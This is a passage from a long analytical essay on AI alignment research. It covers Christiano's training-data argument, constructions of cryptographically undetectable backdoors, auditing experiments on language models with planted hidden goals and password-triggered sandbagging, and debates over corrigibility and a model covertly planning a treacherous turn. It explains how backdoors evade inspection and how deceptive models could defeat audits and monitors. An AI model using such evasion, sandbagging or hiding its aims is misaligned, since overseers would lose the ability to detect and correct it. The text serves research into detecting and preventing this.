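1. A malign failure, being competent, takes intelligence.
2. Gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data.
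3. A malign failure therefore has to use machinery that also runs during training.
4. Researchers can look for that machinery by watching the model process its training data, without analysing everything it might ever do.

A small calculation shows why gradient descent can't develop an unused part. Suppose the output of the AI that runs warehouses is

y = f(x) + g(x) · h(x),

where f does the ordinary work, h could plan how to falsify delivery reports, and g is a switch that is either 0 or 1. If φ is a parameter of h, gradient descent changes it in proportion to

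∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂y · g(x) · ∂h/∂φ.

If g is 0 on every training input, this product is always 0, and φ keeps its random starting value. If the switch then turned on in real use, h would add noise to the output. The noise might send trucks to the wrong depot, but it would not produce a clever plan to falsify the reports.

The argument doesn't help much with benign failures. If a model handles a flood badly because no part of it learned about floods, there may be nothing to find. The argument also doesn't cover models that somebody built or altered by hand. Christiano warned that the whole discussion was extremely subtle and that it was easy to go wrong without being more precise.

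He also thought that people probably need to be much smarter than a model to understand its thoughts deeply. If amplification kept the overseer smarter than the model, research on models that do tasks within human abilities could remain relevant as AI improved.

### Machinery with more than one use

The calculation above covers a part that is useful only for the malign goal, but a capable model may not need such a part. Suppose the warehouse AI has a general planner that takes a goal and a situation and returns a plan. In training the goal is always prompt delivery, and gradient descent makes the planner very good. If the goal later changed to controlling the delivery reports, the same planner could plan for that instead. The only part specific to the failure would be whatever changes the goal, and that part might be quite simple.

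Christiano's conclusion still holds here, because the planner runs on every training example. But a researcher watching the planner would see it plan deliveries, as intended. To predict the failure, the researcher would also need to know that the planner can accept another goal and what would cause it to do so.

Detecting a malign goal is harder in language models because their training text includes crime novels and accounts of fraud. A model that predicts such text well needs some skill at working out how people deceive one another. Finding this skill active during training would therefore not be evidence of a malign goal.

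It is also possible for every part of a mechanism to run constantly without any part looking suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example found by Thomas Read. An ordinary formula reads n bits and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. An altered version passes a running value v along the bits, starting with v₁ = x₁, and outputs vₙ₋₁, where

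vₖ = (vₖ₋₁ or (xₙ and xₖ)) and xₖ.

If the last bit, xₙ, is 1, vₖ equals xₖ, and the output matches the ordinary formula's. If the last bit is 0, vₖ is 1 only when all the bits up to xₖ are 1. The two formulas therefore disagree on exactly one input, a row of ones followed by a zero. A random 41-bit input has about a one in 2 trillion chance of being that row.

Yet on random inputs, every logical operation in the altered formula receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. Someone who checked each operation separately would see nothing unusual, even while the formula was processing the trigger. The rare event is the combination of a late running value of 1 and a last bit of 0. A researcher might think to check that pair in a short formula, but a large network has far too many combinations to check. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might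 first rewrite the formula to make the rare condition easier to see.

A person designed this formula, so it isn't evidence that gradient descent would produce anything like it, but it does show that machinery can be active in training without being recognisable there. A similar problem weakens the alien story. A human who spends all day on mathematics may never think about escape until somebody leaves a door open, and can then use the same general intelligence to plan one. A mind reader who looked earlier would have to infer the escape from an ordinary wish to live.

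Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that transparency seems to add safety without providing a guarantee, because researchers probably cannot guarantee that their tools will show them every possible failure in a form they understand. He also thought that looking only at training data assumed AI systems would not generalize well beyond it. He was somewhat sympathetic to that assumption but not confident in it, especially for general intelligence.

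Christiano replied that he did not intend to assume this, and that a model might behave very intelligently in situations it had never encountered. He claimed that the parts responsible must have done something during training, since only optimizing performance on the training data makes the model intelligent. Shah said the argument was now clearer to him. The reply answers the objection about generalization, but it doesn't show that people would recognize what they saw.

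### Training against what the tools reveal

If the tools reveal a failure, the natural next step is to create training examples that correct it, as in adversarial training. Christiano thought this would put much more stress on the tools than using them only to look for failures. After many rounds of training, the only failures left might be ones that people could not understand.

Selection can mislead developers even without training against the tools. Suppose a tool detects 90% of malign models and never flags a benign one, and developers discard every model it flags. If half of all training runs produce malign models, about 9% of the models that pass will be malign. If 99% of runs do, about 91% of those that pass will be malign. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but the developers may not know which case they are in.

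Training directly against the tool is riskier because the 90% may not stay fixed. Gradient descent favours any change that lowers the penalty, whether it removes the failure or only makes the tool report less of it. Christiano therefore recommended training against the tool only to developers with a great deal of faith in their methods. He advised developers who were at all unsure to treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. In the example, that would mean trying to reduce the 99%, since a failure found early is evidence that the training method often produces such failures.

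### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some models can contain a backdoor that no practical amount of inspection would reveal. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could add a backdoor and then charge customers to find out which few digits of their application to change to get it approved.

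Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the output. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. But someone who reads the model's code might notice the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

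The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with a full description of the model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that builds a classifier of the form

sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The method draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered vectors from honestly drawn ones. The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with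 the random numbers.

This also limits verification. Suppose an honest training method always produced classifiers that small changes to the input could not fool. A dishonest trainer could use the same approach to make classifiers that are indistinguishable from the honest ones, but in which every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label. An efficient verifier that never certified a bad classifier would then have to answer "don't know" about nearly all the honest ones too.

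The theorem for fully inspectable models covers two simple methods: random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Both methods keep the trainer's random numbers in the finished model, whereas gradient descent changes them in most neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could survive that change, though the signature backdoor can survive further gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are.

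In each theorem someone designs the backdoor, so the theorems don't contradict Christiano's argument about training data. They do rule out an inspection method that would clear any model, whoever made it. This matters more to a regulator or a customer than to a developer who controls the whole training process.

### Replacing the attacker with ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues studied an easier task for the defender. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all, the defender receives one input while the model is in use and must decide whether it is the trigger. They defined this as a game:

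1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function f and a distribution of inputs D.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that almost always agree and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

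With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the functions the attacker may choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. To do this, the defender trains new models on samples of the suspect model's answers, keeping the samples small enough that most contain no input the backdoor affects. If a majority of the new models disagree with the suspect model on the given input, the defender rejects the input.

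The defender can lose if its computing time is realistic. The proof uses an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent versions was the original. If suitable obfuscators and one-way functions exist, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input, and any efficient defender shown that input will do hardly better than chance. Circuits of this kind are about as expressive as neural networks.

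One positive result, for decision trees, is close to what transparency researchers hope for. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its bits. To change a tree's answer on very few inputs, an attacker needs a long series of questions that few inputs pass through. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than about a one in a million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 questions deep. This defence examines how the model reached its answer, without any training. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, but they had few examples. Read's formula shows how an attacker might defeat a simple mechanistic defence.

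All of this was meant as an analogy for a deceptively aligned model waiting for training to end. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers what changes when ordinary training produces the model. Some changes help the defender. Training is very unlikely to build a cryptographic obfuscator by accident, though most trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand. Developers can also observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and ARC hopes that a record of training might help in a similar way.

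Other changes help the deceptive model. Its trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training and isn't picked at random, so the assumption that made defence possible no longer holds. Training new models for comparison may not help, because the process that made the first model deceptive could make the new ones deceptive too. The requirement that ε be small is more realistic, since training would probably remove a deceptive behaviour that appeared often. ARC's positive theorem therefore gives little direct reassurance about deceptive alignment, and its negative theorem is a warning about what could happen in the worst case.

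A newer result, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), covers attackers who can influence a model only through its training data. The attacker labels some training examples according to a secret rule. If training on those labels teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

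This suggests that hiding a rule cryptographically requires control of something beyond ordinary labelled data, such as the weights or the random numbers. But the defender in the theorem already has examples of the trigger. A developer who suspects deceptive alignment usually has none, and Kaneko's result doesn't show how to find out whether a trigger exists. A deceptive model might also work out its own rule for when to defect, and that rule would not appear in the training labels.

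### Audits of models with planted behaviour

The theorems concern what is possible in the worst case, while auditing experiments measure how well current tools work on language models in which researchers have hidden something. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents uncovered a planted goal, and that Anthropic was using the agents to help audit models such as Claude 4. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test in *AuditBench*, making 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

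An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write a user's messages, prepared by a helper AI | 53.2% |
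| Openings for the model's answers, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group, but made results slightly worse on the hardest. The steering tool sometimes made models describe faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

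Finding a clue was also easier than understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features revealed some related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool revealed features about AI regulation, and the investigator found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that don't use the model's internal activity.

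The experiment also provides some evidence for Christiano's warning about selection, because it shows that training can remove a sign of a problem without removing the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts that made the models confess, then trained the models not to. Confessions became much rarer, but the behaviours remained. For models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. This isn't a clean test of the warning, because the training against confession also rewarded the hidden behaviour.

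A successful audit shows that a model has a problem, but an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that it has none. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises false alarms, then finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5% when the audit's success rate is 58%, and only to about 8% when it is 22%. Repeating the audit may not help much, because success depends heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

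Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, three of four human teams detected a hidden reward-hacking objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder experiment run by AISI. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other team had to identify those two.

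After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. These rates are rough because there were only five models and one auditing team.

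The auditors also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, which worked better than studying the model's answers. But probes also gave false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging but that the first team had taught odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. Other researchers have used probes to detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* defect. Such a probe can flag a trigger in the current input, but finding nothing on ordinary inputs doesn't show that the model has no trigger.

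Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now, though models with passwords may be easier to fix than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The method also requires knowing which test the model is failing on purpose, because training on other tests did not work.

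Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the simplest way to look for a hidden aim. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned much of what they knew about the agents' motives this way. A written plan to cheat is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of a written plan is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to write down a plan. Taylor and colleagues think that models which reason about sandbagging could be easier to catch, or harder if they adapt to resist the auditors. If a developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the plans could disappear from the text and still guide what the model does, which is the problem Christiano described.

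## Whether gradient descent can produce a system that never fails badly

Adversarial training, verification and transparency are useful only if training can produce a model that never fails badly. Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent could do this, and he and Christiano argued about it in 2018 in the comments under *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano's best guess was that half their disagreement was about whether anything like gradient descent could achieve a worst-case guarantee, and the other half was about whether amplification could combine weak agents into a stronger one without creating new optimization that resists correction.

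### Building a strong agent out of weak ones

Yudkowsky distrusted plans that reach a powerful system through many small steps when nobody knows how to build that system directly. Engineers who want an airplane study aerodynamics rather than building birds and fastening them together into larger and larger platforms. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by MIRI the same year, he complained that Christiano's answer to one difficulty often seemed to make another worse. He could not see a version of the plan that dealt with all the difficulties at once.

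Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system is aligned whenever its parts are. He thought misalignment resulted from specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that weren't subject to those pressures and combine them without introducing any. He conceded that someone with a safe method of amplification could probably also use it to build a safe AI directly, given enormous resources, and that this was a good reason to expect amplification to be hard.

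Yudkowsky thought a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. If so, the first agent in the chain would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and gradient descent would have to align it. Christiano agreed that his plan depended on the AI trained by gradient descent working.

### Training for X and getting something close to X

Yudkowsky thought Christiano kept reasoning as though training for X produces X. Yudkowsky expected training to produce a model that mostly conforms to X but departs from it, in ways nobody predicted, on some inputs that look ordinary. He called these inputs "squiggles". The adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are squiggles. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

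A powerful system would also tend to find, on its own, the rare cases it misjudges, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unlike most plans. Suppose an AI that runs warehouses has learned to judge whether a plan leaves people in control, and is wrong about one plan in a million. If it considers a billion plans, it misjudges about a thousand. One of those may well score highest, since the AI has more ways to speed up deliveries if it can take control away from people.

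Christiano did not see why squiggles were a special problem, since developers can train a system on the strange inputs it generates and repeat the process. He agreed that this is not enough when a single failure could leave developers unable to correct the system. For those cases, he hoped to find a model that leaves a very wide margin around anything irreversible, so that it would not have to match X exactly. This requires that leaving the margin doesn't make the model's job much harder, and that training can distinguish models that always leave it from models that sometimes don't.

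A margin can absorb errors of limited size. If an action becomes irreversible at 90 on some scale of danger, and the model's estimates are never off by more than 20, the model can stay safe by refusing everything it rates above 60. But the error on a squiggle may be much larger than 20. For example, an image classifier can be almost certain of the wrong label after a tiny change to a picture. Christiano's margin therefore works only if the model never makes a huge error. This is easier to achieve than accuracy everywhere, but it is still a worst-case requirement.

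Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles by the time people tried to build AGI with machine learning. He has been right so far, since attackers can still jailbreak leading models. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably make image classifiers robust, given enough data and a large enough network. Neither prediction is a direct test of Christiano's main hope, which is about malign failures.

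Another commenter doubted that developers could treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, easy requirement. If people use an AI to help prevent nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is most of the job. Dividing the work into many small decisions helps if the mistakes are independent, but a mistaken view of the world would affect many decisions at once. The commenter wrote the goal of good average performance without catastrophes as

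V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max over o of c(o, π(o)),

where the policy π responds to an observation o with an action a, f measures performance and c measures how catastrophic a response is. Both terms score one decision at a time, so V can miss how decisions fit together. Suppose two copies of an AI have to meet, either at a station or at a harbour. Each place is equally good for either copy on its own, so V gives the same score to a policy that brings them together and one that sends them to different places.

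Christiano answered that the overseer could score each decision by its effect given what the rest of the system was likely to do. He never intended the catastrophe term to correct for everything else V leaves out. This reply is reasonable, but it again relies on an overseer who understands the consequences of each decision.

They also disagreed about how much work alignment would take. Yudkowsky expected "Project Chaos and Software Despair" from any attempt to use gradient descent to reproduce human-level thinking faithfully. He cited generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to detect them. The technique had not quickly become stable, he said. Christiano replied that its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got it working on the night he thought of it. Christiano would be content if alignment went similarly, as long as the extra work didn't grow with the cost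 of the AI and could be done alongside the AI's development.

Christiano compared this to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first but can then use longer keys as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment would scale like this at more than one in three, and summarised Yudkowsky's view as a more than 90% chance that it would not. These estimates are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Christiano added that even if Yudkowsky fully convinced him on this point, he would still be far from agreeing with MIRI's public position.

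### Whether deference is an unnatural way to think

Yudkowsky thought that corrigibility probably had a core simpler than the whole of human values, but that training on human judgments would be very unlikely to find it. He illustrated this with a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime. It would act on the belief even to its own disadvantage, never learn that 51 is 3 × 17 or repair the gap, and reason brilliantly about everything else. Such a mind is possible, but people could not expect to produce it by labelling many examples of what they thought it would do.

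He considered deference similarly unnatural, because almost any detailed way of thinking about how to achieve things gives an agent reasons not to defer. He could imagine a person of ordinary intelligence deferring to aliens who eat babies, but found it harder to imagine that deference lasting once the person was vastly more intelligent, understood the aliens exactly and could rewrite their own mind.

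A later commenter objected that better reasoning destroys a value based on a factual error, but deference need not be based on one. The commenter described wanting, to some extent, to give everyone more resources to use as they liked, and asked how greater intelligence would affect that wish. This is a good objection to the comparison with 51. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for an agent that also has other goals, since deferring will sometimes require it to give up something it wants.

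Christiano thought they were discussing different problems, and he separated three questions.

1. Can several agents be combined into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimization?
2. If a model has to be corrigible on all inputs as well as good at its task, how much bigger does it need to be?
3. If training makes a model corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to be corrigible in a new one?

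He thought Yudkowsky mostly had the third question in mind, and said he didn't care about it. He later called that statement much too strong. He did care how well corrigibility generalizes, but his plan made more pessimistic assumptions and did not rely on corrigibility generalizing well.

In his plan, developers require the model to be corrigible on every input and search for violations, so they should not have to trust it in situations they haven't covered. It then matters how much larger corrigibility makes the model. If a corrigible warehouse AI needs 1% more parameters than an ordinary one, companies might hardly notice. If it needs ten times as many, some of them will probably use the ordinary one.

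One commenter suspected that nobody could state corrigibility precisely enough for a worst-case guarantee without first understanding agency, which MIRI was studying. Christiano answered that a person can build something the wind will push without completely defining wind, as long as they know enough about it to design a sail. But a sailmaker can also test the sail in the wind, whereas developers can't safely test an AI in every situation where it might stop deferring.

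If the search for failures misses a kind of situation, the model's behaviour there depends on how its training generalizes. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there, but to build a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The AI equivalent of the storm comes after a system has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. The essay concludes that testing and patching is almost guaranteed to fail, because developers will run out of visible problems to fix before the important ones appear.

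Christiano's plan partly addresses this problem. The ten projects can be part of the input, so an adversary can test what the model would do after them. But the adversary would have to predict where the thinking in those projects would lead, and even the model itself may be unable to predict that.

### An agent that spends 1% of its thinking on defection

Another commenter described an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% on whether and how to carry out a treacherous turn. The commenter listed six assumptions behind this worry and asked Christiano which he rejected.

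1. Past a certain level of ability, it makes sense to describe trained agents as maximizing the short-term reward their overseer gives them.
2. If they use timeless decision theory, in which an agent considers what follows from being the kind of agent that makes a given choice, they will in effect pursue their users' longer-term interests, because this policy raises their expected reward.
3. Agents that maximize future reward signals are hopelessly incorrigible.
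4. Training could therefore produce the 99%/1% agent.
5. There are so many ways to hide the 1% that an overseer would need a complete understanding of the agent's thinking to find it.
6. Nothing like current transparency techniques can provide such an understanding.

Christiano said all three of his techniques were meant to deal with the threat described in the fourth assumption. He called the second assumption a non sequitur, because training selects against a policy that tries to raise its own future reward unless it looks good throughout training. For his purposes, such a policy is no different from one that has some other goal and is waiting for its chance. He thought the real disagreement was over the fifth assumption.

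Christiano thought an overseer could catch the agent without understanding all of its thinking. If the agent can use 1% of its thinking to decide whether to defect, an adversary that shares its parameters may be able to use the same 1% to find situations where it would defect. The overseer could also look inside the model for the computation that considers defecting. If the agent works to hide this computation, the overseer can look for the hiding instead. Verification might rule out the behaviour over a range of inputs. The fifth assumption requires that every such approach fail, and Christiano thought a vague intuition was a poor basis for such a general claim.

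The fifth assumption is too strong as stated, but rejecting it doesn't show that a partial understanding would be enough. The commenter replied that the agent might look very cautiously for signs of a test and nearly always do nothing. Adversarial training would make those signs less reliable, but it might not stop the agent from looking for them.

The commenter also asked whether gradient descent would remove the 1% anyway, since an agent that used all its thinking on the task should earn more reward. Christiano did not think this was enough to make bad behaviour unlikely. The lost reward might be very small, and gradient descent can recover it only if a series of small changes leads to a better model. He hoped that regularization, which penalizes unnecessary complexity during training, would make malign thinking share more machinery with useful thinking, making it easier to find.

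### How good the search has to be

Christiano's criterion for success is that if there is an input on which the model would behave badly, the adversary should be much more likely to find it during training than the model is to encounter it in use. If this holds, a model that still earns high reward after the adversary's search will probably not behave badly in use.

Suppose the search has a 99% chance of finding a particular trigger, and the model has a 1% chance of encountering it in use. If these chances are independent, the search will miss the trigger and the model will then fail in use in about one in 10,000 cases. The chances are not independent for the 99%/1% agent, because it looks for triggers that are common in use and rare in tests.

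Christiano's remedy was again to give the adversary advantages. For example, the adversary might only have to find conditions under which the model fails to immediately shut down a malicious scheme it has already started. The adversary could then begin in the middle of a scheme, without having to find an input that would cause the model to start one.

The adversary would be a trained system that performs well only on average. A commenter pointed out that the adversary might test almost every model well and still fail on the one that mattered. Christiano proposed spending about half of the adversary's training on repeatedly testing the current model, so that it could not do this badly and still perform well on average. He called turning an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one "the magic we want". If the adversary failed 10% of the time, 10% of these tests would fail, but this would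 not mean that the model failed on 10% of inputs.

Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. An adversary that can't recognise some kind of flaw will miss it every time. A regret bound, which limits the learner's total mistakes, doesn't rule this out. The commenter noted that if the learner had made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allowed, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano replied that developers could run 1,001 tests, probably still a tiny fraction of training, and could also freeze a promising model and test it for much longer. But he said that nobody knows the exact bound, so nobody knows how many tests would be enough.

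He thought randomness inside a model would probably give it some chance of behaving malignly on any input, so developers might need several models to agree before the system acted.

### The chance that a model which passes is malign

Christiano added that the required strength of the search depends on how overwhelming the prior for malign behaviour is. The prior here is the share of training runs that would produce a malign model before any search. The earlier example of a transparency tool that catches 90% of malign models is one case of a general formula. If a search catches a fraction s of malign models and never flags a benign one, then among the models that pass

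odds of malign = prior odds of malign × (1 − s).

For instance, a prior of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, and a search that catches 99% lowers them only to about 10 to 1.

| Malign before the search | Malign among models that pass, if the search catches 99% | Malign models the search can miss if only 1% of those that pass are to be malign | Average training runs before one passes, if the search catches 99% |
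|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 99 | 2 |
| 90% | 8% | 1 in about 900 | 9 |
| 99% | 50% | 1 in about 10,000 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 1 in about 99,000 | 91 |

A developer has to estimate both the prior and s. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test detects 60% of problems than if it detects 99%. The prior may be even harder to estimate. When several possible models behave identically in training, which one results depends on training's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* agrees that researchers do not understand these biases well, and AISI still lists them as a topic for research. Two developers with the same test results could therefore reasonably reach very different conclusions.

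The table also assumes that developers discard every model that fails and start again independently. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this assumption matters. Suppose only 10% of runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers retrain from scratch until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train directly against the test, and any misaligned model can learn to pass with a slight change, the chance probably falls back to about 10%. The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a phrase works fairly well, but advertising a prize for translating it attracts people who have looked it up.

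*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training against a test can also make more of the models aligned, especially before a model's values have settled. In the example, training that made the test completely useless would still be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. Nobody knows how often this would happen. The question matters for Christiano's plan because adversarial training also trains the model on the failures it finds.

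Repeated failures are also evidence that a training method usually produces malign models. Suppose a developer thinks the share of runs that produce malign models is equally likely to be 50% or 99.9%, and has a search that catches 99% of malign models. If the first model passes, the chance that it is malign is about 3%. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is malign is about 38%. This supports Christiano's advice to rework the project after a failure instead of trying again until a model passes.

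Failed runs are also expensive. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* supposes that each run costs $10 billion and that a company will tolerate discarding only a few runs. At that price, the 91 runs in the last row of the table would cost $910 billion, and the model that finally passed would probably still be malign.

### Idealised induction has a similar problem

In the comments under *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Christiano did not think MIRI could avoid these problems by designing a reasoner from principles instead of training one. He said that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning.

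Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that needs unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. This weighting is called the universal prior. The method discards programs as they turn out to be wrong, and predicts whatever the programs with most of the remaining weight predict.

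Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument that some of the programs with the most weight may be malign.

1. A short program can simulate an entire universe. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, take very few bits but can produce very complex patterns.
2. Intelligent beings with goals of their own may well evolve in some of these universes.
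3. Those beings could work out that somebody elsewhere might be using the universal prior to make decisions.
4. They could then arrange for their universe to output correct predictions for a long time, and change them when an important decision depends on the answer.

An honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and which of the universe's data the predictor is receiving. Picking out the data from one particular camera, for example, may take many bits. The beings in a malign program can work out for themselves which data matter, so their program might be shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight of the honest one.

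The malign program acts like a system that behaves well until a treacherous turn. Solomonoff induction's mathematical guarantee does not rule out such a program, because the guarantee limits only the predictor's total loss. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, Solomonoff induction can lose at most about 1,000 bits in total. Assigning a one-in-a-million probability to what actually happens adds about 20 bits of loss, so the predictor could make this error 50 times, each time when accuracy matters most. Logical inductors also have long-run performance guarantees that allow individual errors.

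Some researchers doubt the argument. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not calculate exactly what the prior's users would predict. One reply was that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency, and that a malign program only needs a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. This reply also makes the argument relevant to predictors with limited computing power. Other critics accept that malign programs have some influence but doubt that they make up most of the prior.

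Another objection is that the prior's predictions may be justified. If the evidence suggests that one's observations come from a simulation whose creators will interfere, a good reasoner should take that seriously. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes how a researcher partly gave up this view. A commenter there suggested that the problem may belong more to decision theory than to prediction, since an agent could refuse to do what such simulators want. If so, part of MIRI's program would be directly relevant.

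Christiano concluded that MIRI would have to formulate induction differently or solve these problems. He thought the most promising solutions would work for both programs. MIRI might learn to look inside an inductor's hypotheses, or identify what makes some of them fail catastrophically and exclude those. Either method could probably help with neural networks. Methods for neural networks could also be applied to inductors, such as adversarial training or acting only when several hypotheses agree.

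Another commenter replied that MIRI should replace the ideal instead of patching it, as it had tried to replace causal decision theory when that theory gave bad answers. If somebody found the replacement, this would be a real advantage of starting from principles. The same article lists a "benign universal prior" among HRAD's topics, so MIRI's supporters could fairly say it was working on the problem. But writing down a design's rule for choosing hypotheses doesn't make the design safe. If the rule selects from a vast set of opaque programs by how well they fit past data, it can select one that fits perfectly until failing is useful.

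Solomonoff induction is an imperfect comparison for neural networks because it considers programs of every length and running time, including some that simulate whole civilisations, which no real network could do. But one agent with the wrong goal could be enough to make a network fail badly, and nobody knows how often gradient descent produces such an agent. Christiano thought MIRI should therefore focus on the difficulties the two research programmes shared, ahead of decision theory and logical uncertainty.

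## How far each program has got

Of the HRAD problems, MIRI came closest to solving logical uncertainty. Its answer was logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical claims. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a claim is true, and the price of a share serves as the claim's probability. A slow process keeps publishing proofs as they trade. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

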